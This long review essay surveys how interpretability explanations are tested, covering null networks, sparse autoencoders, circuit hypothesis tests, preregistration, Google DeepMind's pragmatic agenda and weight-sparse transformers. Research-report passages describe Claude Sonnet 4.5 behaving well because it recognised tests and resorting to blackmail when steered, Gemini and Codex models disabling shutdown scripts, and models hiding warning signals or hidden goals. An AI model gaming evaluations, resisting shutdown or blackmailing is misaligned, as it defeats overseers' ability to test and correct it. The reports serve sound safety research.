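Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a simplified model that a researcher fits to a network, much as a statistician fits a curve to data. They describe any interpretability task by three choices:

- the **queries**, which are the questions about the network that the explanation should answer, and how much weight each one gets;
- the **admissible explanations**, such as all circuits below a certain size or all linear probes; and
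- the **error measure**, which scores the difference between the explanation's answer and the network's.

For agreement in Pythia-1b, a query might be how far the model favours "are" over "is" after a researcher replaces the activations of a certain head. The admissible explanations might be all circuits with at most 20 components, and the error might be the difference between the predicted and measured agreement gaps. The overall error of an explanation *e* is then its average over the queries *q*:

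*L*(*e*) = E*q*~*μ* [ *D*(network's answer to *q*, answer to *q* from *e*) ]

Here *μ* is the distribution of queries and *D* is the error measure. Many existing scores fit this form. For instance, interchange-intervention accuracy is one minus this error for a particular choice of all three.

The framework separates four kinds of failure that researchers often lump together:

1. **Estimation error.** The result changes with the random seed, the sample of data or the settings, or the researcher has run many tests without correcting for them.
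2. **Misspecification.** Even the best admissible explanation answers the queries poorly. If a network represents number in a non-linear way, no linear probe will describe it well.
3. **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations answer the queries equally well.
4. **A mismatch between measurement and claim.** A researcher shows that a probe can read the subject's number and reports that the network computes it.

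Ordinary statistical practice can deal with the first of these, and a high remaining error is a sign of the second. Comparison with other networks helps with the fourth. Méloux and colleagues consider non-identifiability the deepest problem because better uncertainty estimates do not remove it.

Once a researcher has chosen the queries, the explanations to compare and the error measure, which explanation has the lowest error is an objective matter, though Méloux and colleagues do not think that there is one correct set of choices. The weakness is that a researcher could choose queries that a favourite explanation answers well. They accept this and ask only that researchers report their choices. Reporting lets readers notice when the queries are easy, but it does not make the test harder.

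### Testing against null networks

A **null network** lacks the mechanism in question but resembles the original in other ways. Usually it has the same architecture with random weights. To test a result, a researcher chooses a measure of success *T*, such as a probe's accuracy, and calculates it for the trained network. The researcher then repeats the whole procedure on *B* null networks, including training a new probe for each. The p-value is

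*p* = (1 + number of null networks whose *T* is at least as high as the trained network's) / (*B* + 1)

If three out of 100 null networks match or beat the trained one, *p* = 4/101, or about 0.04. Adding one to the numerator and denominator keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen threshold. The smallest possible p-value is about 0.048 with 20 null networks and 0.0099 with 100, so 20 are enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

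Méloux and colleagues tried this on three tasks, each with 100 null networks. In the first, they trained probes to predict from each layer of BERT whether a film review was positive or negative. The probes did far better than random guessing at every layer, but no layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from the random copies.

A likely reason is that a random network still gives each word its own vector. The average of these vectors over a sentence works as a scrambled word count, from which a probe can learn which words tend to appear in bad reviews. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, and failing to detect a difference is not strong evidence that there is none.

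The second task was to label words by part of speech, such as noun or verb. Every layer again did well compared with always guessing the most common label, but only the middle layers beat the random networks. Méloux and colleagues warn against concluding that the other layers lack this information, because much of it is already in the vectors for individual words and survives a pass through random layers. The comparison with random networks distinguishes information the trained layers added from information a probe could read anyway.

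The third task repeated a well-known experiment on whether language models contain a map of the world. Linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. The researchers kept the model's trained word vectors, or embeddings, and randomised the layers after them. The score was *R*², the share of the variation in the coordinates that a probe accounts for:

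| Where the probe read | Result |
|---|---|
| Embeddings, before any layer | *R*² of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations above random guessing |
| Last layer, with random weights | *R*² of about 0.38 |
| Final layers, with trained weights | About 25 standard deviations above the random networks |

So the trained layers improve the map, but the probes could already read much of it from the embeddings. Comparing the probes only with random guessing would have led us to credit the whole map to the later layers. But the embeddings were also trained, so this test can't show whether training produced the map. Testing that would require null networks whose embeddings are random too.

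### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders often produce features that people can easily describe, and researchers have treated this as a sign that the features are real. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a common method of scoring these descriptions distinguishes a trained model from a random one. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

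The scoring is automatic because one autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. Using only this description, the model then judges whether the words marked in more passages are where the feature was active. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Heap and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder.

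In many settings, the features of random models scored about as well as those of trained ones. The gap was wider for the smallest model than for larger ones. As a control, the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, and scores fell to near chance. The scores therefore depended on each word keeping the same vector, but they did not measure whether the model had learned anything.

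Examples from Pythia-6.9b suggest that they measured how easily a feature can be described. In the version with random layers, one feature was active on the word "small" and another on "tasks". Such features are easy to describe, and they exist because the same word always enters the network as the same vector. In the trained model, one feature responded to phrases about economic development.

Heap and colleagues captured this difference, which the description scores had not shown, by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. The spread increased in later layers of the trained model, as expected if the features became more abstract, but usually stayed lower in the random models. The researchers call the measure preliminary and do not treat it as a direct measure of abstractness.

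They also say that autoencoders may still find meaningful features in trained models. Because features from random networks get similar scores, a high score is poor evidence that the network learned a feature, though it is good evidence that people can describe it.

### Putting published circuits to the test

Researchers often support a circuit with a percentage, such as the share of a model's performance that it preserves. It is hard to know what to make of such a figure without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore developed statistical tests for three properties that an ideal circuit should have:

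- **Equivalence.** The circuit does the task as well as the full model, so each should outperform the other on about half of the examples.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains bears no relation to the performance of the original model.
- **Minimality.** The circuit contains no unnecessary connections.

The last test needs a way to recognise an unnecessary connection. Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing a connection from one of them. They counted one of the circuit's own connections as unnecessary if removing it had no more effect than that.

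They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from small transformers that a compiler called Tracr had built from known programs, one to reverse a sequence and the other to calculate how much of it consists of the letter x. Researchers had found the other four in trained models:

- The induction circuit continues a repeated pattern, so that "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" leads to "ley".
- The indirect-object circuit completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".
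- The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.
- The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
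| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The docstring result is unclear because Shi and colleagues report in their main results that this circuit is minimal, but report in their appendix that fewer than half of its connections made a significant difference.

None of the four circuits from trained models came close to passing the equivalence test. The indirect-object circuit outperformed the full model on 24% of examples and the others did so on 10% or less, while passing required between 40% and 60%. Some circuits were also much larger than necessary. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit and about 20% of those in the indirect-object circuit with little effect on how closely each circuit matched the model.

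A circuit can fail these demanding standards and still contain important components. Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with random ones. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits matched the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model, and the induction and docstring circuits did better than random circuits 30% of its size. This is strong evidence that the researchers had not merely picked a lucky set of connections.

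Removing a circuit was a less reliable test. When Shi and colleagues replaced the removed activations with ones from similar sentences, removing the circuit for the indirect-object or greater-than task did more damage than removing the entire model. This did not happen when they set the activations to zero. The result makes little sense if damage measures importance, and they conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

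Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a circuit passes whenever the test doesn't detect a problem, and a weak test detects fewer problems. Shi and colleagues did not study how often these tests miss real problems, so the induction circuit's pass on independence is weaker evidence than it looks, especially since its dataset contained only 40 passages of text. By Mayo's standard, we would need to know how likely the test was to detect remaining dependence of a given size before counting the pass as good evidence of independence.

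### Predictions, assumptions and code

Researchers who see the results before choosing a test can often pick one that their explanation passes. Preregistration prevents this by requiring them to record their predictions and thresholds in advance. *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud) proposes three stages for testing a mechanistic claim. The researcher predicts what will happen in new networks, intervenes on the mechanism with proper controls, and then checks whether the claim holds under different conditions.

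Bugaud tried this on simple recurrent networks, testing a claim about parts of their internal state that do not vary with the input. Predictions for 300 new networks scored 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Editing the weights broke the proposed mechanism in all 393 attempts. The claim also held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale, with the same settings. More importantly, 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses missed thresholds set in advance, which shows that the procedure could reject a claim.

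Bugaud's method suits claims about a population of networks. A large commercial model may have been trained only once, and training 300 more would be infeasible. Researchers can still register predictions about new inputs or interventions, but these support a claim about that model alone.

Thresholds chosen in advance can also be impossible to fail. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) set four before analysing a small transformer that tracks nested brackets. Two required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of changing a component, and the results exceeded 0.9995. McCann admits that this was no achievement, because the prediction formula was mathematically equivalent to the measurement. A third threshold was also certain to be met. The fourth was a real test of the model's behaviour, and the account failed it, with an error 1.74 times the limit.

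The same thresholds became informative when McCann used one trained network to predict the effects of changes in others. The correlations fell to between 0.52 and 0.69, well short of 0.99. McCann says this failure could not be explained away because the thresholds were fixed, which led to a new hypothesis about how the networks differ.

In the position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that "validation is not identification": a good score shows that an intervention had the expected effect, but concluding that the proposed mechanism was responsible requires further assumptions. They want researchers to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy for establishing it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false.

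For the agreement circuit in Pythia-1b, one assumption might be that patching the layer-13 head does not activate a normally inactive route. Another might be that the agreement gap measures the behaviour of interest. A claim that the circuit is the whole mechanism would also assume that no other components carry the signal, but Yao and colleagues already found that others do.

Lin and Liu support their proposal with audits of published research. In ten papers they chose by hand, they found no section devoted to such assumptions, although six papers discussed them in part. A larger audit of 30 papers also found none, but its coders saw only the abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they would probably have missed any such section. By Mayo's standard, the larger audit was hardly a test. The smaller one is better evidence, but only about the papers it covered.

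Even a well-designed test is worth little if the researchers did not run it as they described. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that evaluates interpretability research by running its code. They tried it on 30 projects, ten by people and 20 by AI agents. Half of the AI agents' projects replicated earlier work, and the other half answered open-ended questions.

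More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility problem. Many were mundane, such as missing software packages, but others affected the conclusions. In one AI-written replication, the report gave a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit and the full model, but the evaluating agent got 0.72. The original code used only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention. Another replication concluded that its results "strongly" supported a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In a third, removing the proposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components.

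The evaluating agent caught 67 of the 87 problems that human experts found, and 51 more that they had missed. The 20 it missed included a neuron's reported average effect that came from a single task. The 90% figure is weak evidence of how often published research fails, since AI agents produced most of the projects and a project counted if it had even one problem. Only one person reviewed each project, and the reviewers were among the study's authors. Still, the examples show why evaluators need to run the analysis as well as read the report. On average, the agent agreed with the experts only about 45% of the time when it couldn't run code, compared with more than 80% when it could.

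### Does every finding need a test?

One objection is that these demands would stifle exploration, because researchers often discover what to test by looking through a network without a definite hypothesis. Olah's team noticed the curve neurons in InceptionV1 before testing what they responded to. Méloux and colleagues accept this point and exempt exploratory work from their framework. Leavitt and Morcos also see intuition as an essential starting point.

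This is a good reason not to demand a p-value for every observation, but the observation remains a hypothesis until someone tests it on new evidence. Suppose a researcher searches thousands of neurons for one that is more active after plural subjects, then cites the same sentences as confirmation. The search would probably have turned up such a neuron whether or not the model used it, just as a search through thousands of voxels turned up activity in the salmon.

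The objection that a random network is too easy to beat is harder to answer. Méloux and colleagues themselves call it "a low bar". Beating it shows that training made a difference, but many incorrect explanations of a trained network, including parasite features, could also pass the test.

Researchers can make the test stricter by comparing the model with a more similar network, such as a copy with only one part randomised or a version from earlier in training. Pythia-1b from early in training is a particularly good comparison for the agreement circuit, because it handled agreement at least as well as the later version but relied mainly on two heads in layer 15. A method that identified the layer-13 head as the main one in both versions would be wrong about the earlier one, and a comparison with random weights might not reveal the mistake.

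A method can also miss a mechanism that is there. Compiled networks, like the two that Shi and colleagues used, help detect this error because researchers know exactly which program each one runs. However, these networks are much simpler than a trained language model, so a method's success on them is weak evidence that it will work on a language model. Researchers also cannot use a comparison network to choose between two explanations that make the same predictions in every test, which can happen when either of two pathways in a network is enough to produce the behaviour.

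## Usefulness as the measure of success

Some researchers take a pragmatic view and count an explanation of a network as successful if it helps someone predict, control or repair the network better than they could have without it. An elaborate analysis therefore has to be compared with simpler ones, because the extra effort isn't justified if it works no better.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, states this view most fully. In it, the company's interpretability team explained why it had stopped trying to reverse engineer entire networks. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already concluded that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead", as Robert Wiblin reported after interviewing him that September.

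### Google DeepMind's change of direction

The team was disappointed by how little progress anyone had made towards complete reverse engineering. Most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models, long chains of reasoning and tool use. Sparse autoencoders leave a persistent error, and when researchers ablate one component, others may compensate. Meanwhile, models had begun to do things that safety researchers could previously only speculate about, such as recognising when someone is testing them.

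The team suspects that some legible structure accounts for the main features of a network's behaviour, but that a long tail of messy rules of thumb also matters for performance. If so, partial explanations can be useful even when complete ones are out of reach.

Google DeepMind wants each project to have a "North Star" and a proxy task. The North Star is an intermediate goal that would help make advanced AI safe. The proxy task is something researchers can attempt on today's models to measure progress towards that goal. For example, the North Star might be to stop future models from behaving differently when they are being tested. The proxy task would then be to find a current model that does this and suppress the behaviour. A proxy task is good if success at it would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the North Star.

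A proxy task can also test understanding directly. For example, a researcher might use an explanation to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving its user. But the team wants the result to make sense without reference to interpretability's own concepts, so it is more impressed by a vector that changes how often a model resorts to blackmail than by a feature that seems to represent test awareness.

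The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning and training a probe, and developing something more complicated only when these fail. It would judge even ambitious reverse engineering by results on tasks rather than by how closely a reconstruction matches the original activations.

The danger is that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it (Goodhart's law). A lie detector that reacts only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark yet miss strategic deception. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a sympathetic review, argues that this risk is present throughout the framework. Google DeepMind's remedy is to keep looking for ways the task and the goal might diverge, but this works only if researchers think of them.

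### Looking inside and watching behaviour

The team's main example is a test of Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on the company's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. It had become much better at recognising the tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded by **steering** the model, which means adding a direction to its activations, or subtracting one, while it runs:

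**x**new = **x** − *α***v**

Here **x** is the original activation, **v** is a direction associated with being tested, and *α* sets the strength of the change. When this direction was subtracted, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best **v** came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used this case to argue for tying research to measurable tasks.

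Working with the model's internals was valuable here because the behavioural alternative, writing more realistic tests, is hard when the model is good at spotting artificial ones. But the 8% figure needs checking, because the vector might have contained something that causes misbehaviour by itself, in which case the model would not have behaved that way in real use. Google DeepMind thinks this unlikely but regards such side effects as a central difficulty. It also reports that several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested without leading it to blackmail anyone. We cannot tell from the change in behaviour whether those vectors removed only the mention and not the awareness, or the successful one did more than remove awareness.

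In another case, researchers explained a model's behaviour without examining its activations. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that the computer would shut down before it had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and let the computer shut down. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The explanation may not cover every model, since the research group Palisade later found that some Codex models, which specialise in coding, occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

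Google DeepMind also reports that a behavioural method worked best for getting models to reveal secret knowledge. The researcher writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. These cases suggest that researchers gain most from internal methods when a model's outputs are misleading and no simple prompt change exposes the problem. The cases are too few to establish a rule, and the team chose them to illustrate its argument.

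### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

The most detailed evidence behind the change of direction comes from an experiment by members of the same team. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders helped detect harmful requests, a task that people outside interpretability care about. They expected a classifier using a few meaningful features to ignore accidental patterns in its training examples and so work better on unfamiliar ones.

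They read the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open language model, at layer 20. The harmful prompts came from a collection of dangerous requests and the harmless ones from a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks, text designed to make a model comply with a harmful request. They also disguised harmless prompts as harmful ones, for instance by quoting a dangerous request and asking only how many words it contained.

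The classifiers were trained on 4,046 examples. Another 1,014 examples were of the same kinds, and a further 3,850 came from different collections and used jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data. The score was AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives an ordinary linear probe's scores and how much they fell when the probe used an autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations.

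| Prompts | Linear probe on the original activations | Fall in score with the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1.0 | 0.0009 |
| New examples of the same kinds | 1.0 | 0.0018 |
| New kinds of example | 0.999 | 0.048 |

The autoencoder had therefore discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts. Classifiers that used a single feature could not fit the training examples well. Classifiers that combined about 20 features could, but they still did worse than the linear probe on the new kinds of prompt, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted. Further training of the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap.

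The features did help expose accidental differences between the two sets of prompts. One of the features that best separated the sets responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. Without this step, the linear probe would probably have learned the same false cues, so the autoencoder contributed to its success.

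Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared sparse autoencoder classifiers with simpler ones across many datasets. The autoencoder classifiers occasionally did better on a particular dataset, but adding them to a set of simpler classifiers did not consistently improve on the simpler classifiers alone. Simpler methods could also find accidental cues and poor-quality data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warn that an autoencoder's reconstruction error may be a poor guide to its value on other tasks. Smith and colleagues mention an exception, an Anthropic study in which autoencoders had a slight advantage at detecting biology-related misuse.

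These results are good evidence against using current autoencoders as classifiers when labelled examples are available, but weaker evidence about whether the features are real parts of the model. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses, in which case even a perfect autoencoder might detect it less well than a probe trained to do so. Smith and colleagues say they are no longer sure an ideal autoencoder should have outperformed the probe. Google DeepMind still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. Probes are poorly suited to this because someone has to choose their target first.

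Features that are easy to describe are not necessarily good for steering either. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders on three language models. They measured interpretability with much the same automatic description scores as Heap and colleagues. To measure steering, they had a language model judge whether the altered output expressed the intended concept, followed the instructions and read fluently. The rank correlation between the two scores was about 0.30, which means that the more interpretable of two randomly chosen autoencoders would also steer better about 65% of the time.

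Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence about the next word. This improved steering by about 53% over the best existing selection method, but the correlation between interpretability and steering performance fell to roughly zero. The finding is about how easily features can be described, so true explanations may still help with steering.

### The case for near-complete understanding

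Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal of fully understanding a network in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, where each run provides a small and possibly misleading clue. A proper debugger lets the programmer inspect the program as it runs, which can expose several false assumptions at once. A full understanding of a network would be most valuable when different hypotheses predict the same behaviour, such as when a model might be hiding its real aims.

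His other argument is that future models will probably be very different from current ones, and someone who understands why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting which changes would break it. A reader of the essay added that developers who train a model against a warning signal in its activations also reward it for hiding the signal. With a deeper understanding, they might correct the cause of the problem instead.

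This is a strong argument for finding out why a method works, but it doesn't show that the understanding has to be nearly complete. Knowing what one steering vector changes might be enough to predict when it will fail. Another reader objected that no person could hold every detail of a large model in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. If ambitious researchers settle for strong but incomplete evidence, their position becomes much closer to the pragmatic one.

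Gao thinks researchers can measure the ambitious programme's progress. They can replace a model's activations with those that an explanation predicts and check whether the model still performs well, or they can apply causal scrubbing to a proposed circuit. He says that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest measures devised so far, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. That leaves plenty of room for improvement, but it also means no one yet knows whether the goal is achievable.

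Other critics think that tests of usefulness will select the wrong research. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that if interpretability must compete with behavioural methods that take little work, the field will keep whatever beats them, whether or not it produces understanding. Some discoveries are also useful indirectly. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives the example of induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated patterns. Researchers found them in transformers, but the discovery led to better state space models, which are a different type of network. A comparison with baselines on the original models would not have revealed this benefit. Google DeepMind accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but believes that too many already do.

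### Networks trained to be readable

The best evidence for the ambitious programme comes from networks trained to be easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually reduced the number, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, which left each neuron with just a few connections.

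They then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could perform it. A node is a neuron or one of the channels that carry numbers into and out of a layer. The algorithm froze all other nodes at their average activation, and the remaining ones had to reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. At any given loss, the circuits were roughly one-sixteenth the size of those from ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

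The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections, and its operation is easy to follow:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at an opening quotation mark of either type. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The same head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model produces.

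This account describes what each part computes from its input, unlike the account of the agreement circuit in Pythia-1b. Gao and colleagues tested the circuits for sufficiency by freezing everything outside them, and for necessity by ablating only the nodes inside them. The circuits could do the tasks alone, and the models did much worse without them. The frozen values were averages over the whole range of training text, which is a stricter test than using averages over examples of the task, because task averages can supply some of the information that the circuit is supposed to compute.

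A more impressive test came from another circuit, which determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, depending on whether it is inside another list. The model detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and produces two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The average falls as more text is added, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues could also make the sparse model close a simple list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before it.

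Google DeepMind would accept this kind of test, since one of its proxy tasks for understanding is handcrafting examples that fool a model. The two camps therefore disagree more about which models are worth explaining than about how to test an explanation. Google DeepMind is wary of very small models because their quirks may not carry over to large ones. The bracket mistake did carry over, but only to ordinary models about as capable as the sparse one.

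Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

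They also do not claim that the circuits are completely faithful. Early results suggested that causal scrubbing, which uses activations from random inputs instead of averages, would be a much harder test to pass. They interpreted three simple-looking circuits by hand, and each took about a day. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the explanation doesn't cover most of what those components do.

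A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the individual non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers have an understandable role, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

To connect their results to ordinary models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment on a second task had a weaker effect. These preliminary results show that a sparse model can help researchers find useful directions in an ordinary one, but the ordinary model may still compute the answer differently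 from the sparse one.

### Explanations as a form of evaluation

Developers usually evaluate a model by its scores, but when two models score equally, one might reason soundly while the other relies on shortcuts that will fail on new inputs. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Isabelle Lee and colleagues argue that a good enough explanation could reveal the difference, and they link each of their three standards to a practical use. Explanations have to be falsifiable if engineers are to rely on them for repairs, reproducible to reveal faulty reasoning behind a correct answer, and predictive to warn of failures that haven't happened yet.

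Their example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with the masculine "el doctor", although the English sentence doesn't give the doctor's gender. Suppose one neuron determines the choice of "el". If every doctor in the researcher's examples is a man and every man is a doctor, the researcher can't tell whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men. If it responds to doctors, the model is inferring gender from profession, which may be an unwanted bias. If it responds to men, the neuron only applies a gender that the model has already determined. Only new examples, such as men with other jobs, can show which explanation is right.

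Lee and colleagues think many current methods fall short of this. An intervention on a feature often changes several behaviours at once or works on some inputs but not on similar ones, and a feature identified in conversations may not carry over to web text. They propose a stricter standard than a simple test of usefulness, because it requires evidence that the explanation will hold in cases where nobody has used it yet.

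### Useful falsehoods and useless truths

The translation example also shows that a false explanation can be useful. An engineer who wrongly believes that the neuron detects doctors could still edit the neuron to change "el" to "la". The edit works because the neuron controls the output, whatever its activity represents. The mistake would matter if the engineer cited the neuron as proof of bias, or expected the edit to leave sentences about other men unchanged.

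A true explanation can be useless for a particular task. We can predict that a competent model will close its quotations correctly without knowing about the quotation-mark circuit. Someone who tested only short lists would have thought the bracket circuit equally useless. An explanation's usefulness depends on the questions people ask, and they may not know in advance which ones will matter.

Usefulness also depends on what other methods can do. Kantamneni and colleagues found flaws in a dataset with simpler methods as well as the autoencoder had. This made the autoencoder less valuable for that purpose, but its features described the data just as accurately as before. It is therefore sensible to require that a method beat a baseline before funding or using it. It would be odd to define a successful explanation the same way, because an explanation could then stop being successful when somebody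 improved a rival method.

Success at a practical task can also leave the mechanism unknown. Smith and colleagues' linear probe detects harmful requests almost perfectly, but the direction it uses may not be the one that determines whether the model refuses. Even a task designed to test understanding can have a shortcut. Samuel Marks and others trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked researchers to find it. Google DeepMind admires the experiment but points out that the researchers could search training data that included some obviously suspicious documents, so some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

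Usefulness is better evidence for an explanation when the explanation leads to a result that simpler accounts would not have predicted. The failure on long nested lists is a good example, because nothing about Python suggests that a list's length should affect how many brackets close it. The Sonnet 4.5 result supports the more modest claim that the subtracted direction affects how the model behaves under test. That may justify further investigation by an auditor checking whether a model is hiding bad behaviour, but it doesn't show that the same method will work on the next model.

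## The case against taking criteria from neuroscience

Taking criteria from neuroscience makes sense only if they have served neuroscientists well, which sceptics doubt. Some point out that neuroscience's standard methods fail on a machine that engineers understand completely. Some neuroscientists question whether breaking a brain into parts can explain complex behaviour at all. Other sceptics reject the goal of describing a network's internal mechanisms and would rather explain the network by its training or large-scale patterns.

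### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried common methods of analysing brain data on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and built a simulation accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, as if it were an animal.

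Engineers already know what a good explanation of this chip looks like. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as registers, which hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit, which adds them. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording could therefore compare each result with the known explanation, which nobody can do for a brain.

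The first analysis used an algorithm to sort the transistors in one region of the chip into several types by their connections, much as neuroscientists classify cells. Some of the types matched real functions, such as storing a value, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor.

Next they damaged the chip by forcing each transistor in turn to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for just one. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The 186 help to perform simple operations, such as addition, that are not specific to any game, but a neuroscientist might conclude that some of them were "Donkey Kong transistors". The pattern probably would not hold for other games.

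Neuroscientists also look for **tuning**, where a neuron's firing rate varies with some property of what an animal sees or does. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and compared each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording show is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arose because both the picture and the transistors' activity changed from one stage of the game to the next.

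The correlations between transistors were also misleading. In the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders, most pairs among 64 transistors were almost uncorrelated, as if they worked independently. But a shuffling test showed that the number switching at the same moment did not follow the pattern independence would produce. Groups of neurons show the same combination of weak pairwise correlations and strong joint activity, and neuroscientists often assume that it reveals something about how neurons interact. Transistors produce nearly the same statistics, though they interact in a very simple way.

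The last analysis used every transistor at once. **Dimensionality reduction** summarises the activity of many units by a few underlying signals. The version Jonas and Kording used finds two tables of non-negative numbers, *W* and *H*, whose product is as close as possible to the recorded activity *X*:

*X* ≈ *WH*

Here *H* contains the signals over time, and *W* gives the weight of each signal in each transistor's activity. They used six signals, because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals that engineers know the chip uses. One of the six closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal for switching between reading and writing memory.

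These matches are real, since the chip does have a clock and does read and write. Researchers who found such matches in a brain would usually take them as a sign that the variables matter to how the brain works. But someone who knows that the chip's activity follows a clock still does not know how the chip adds two numbers or what it does with an instruction.

Jonas and Kording also applied Granger causality to the average activity of regions of the chip. This method counts one signal as a cause of another if the first signal's past improves predictions of the second's future. It correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. In Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it wrongly found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. Nobody could have told the true links from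 the false ones without a diagram of the chip.

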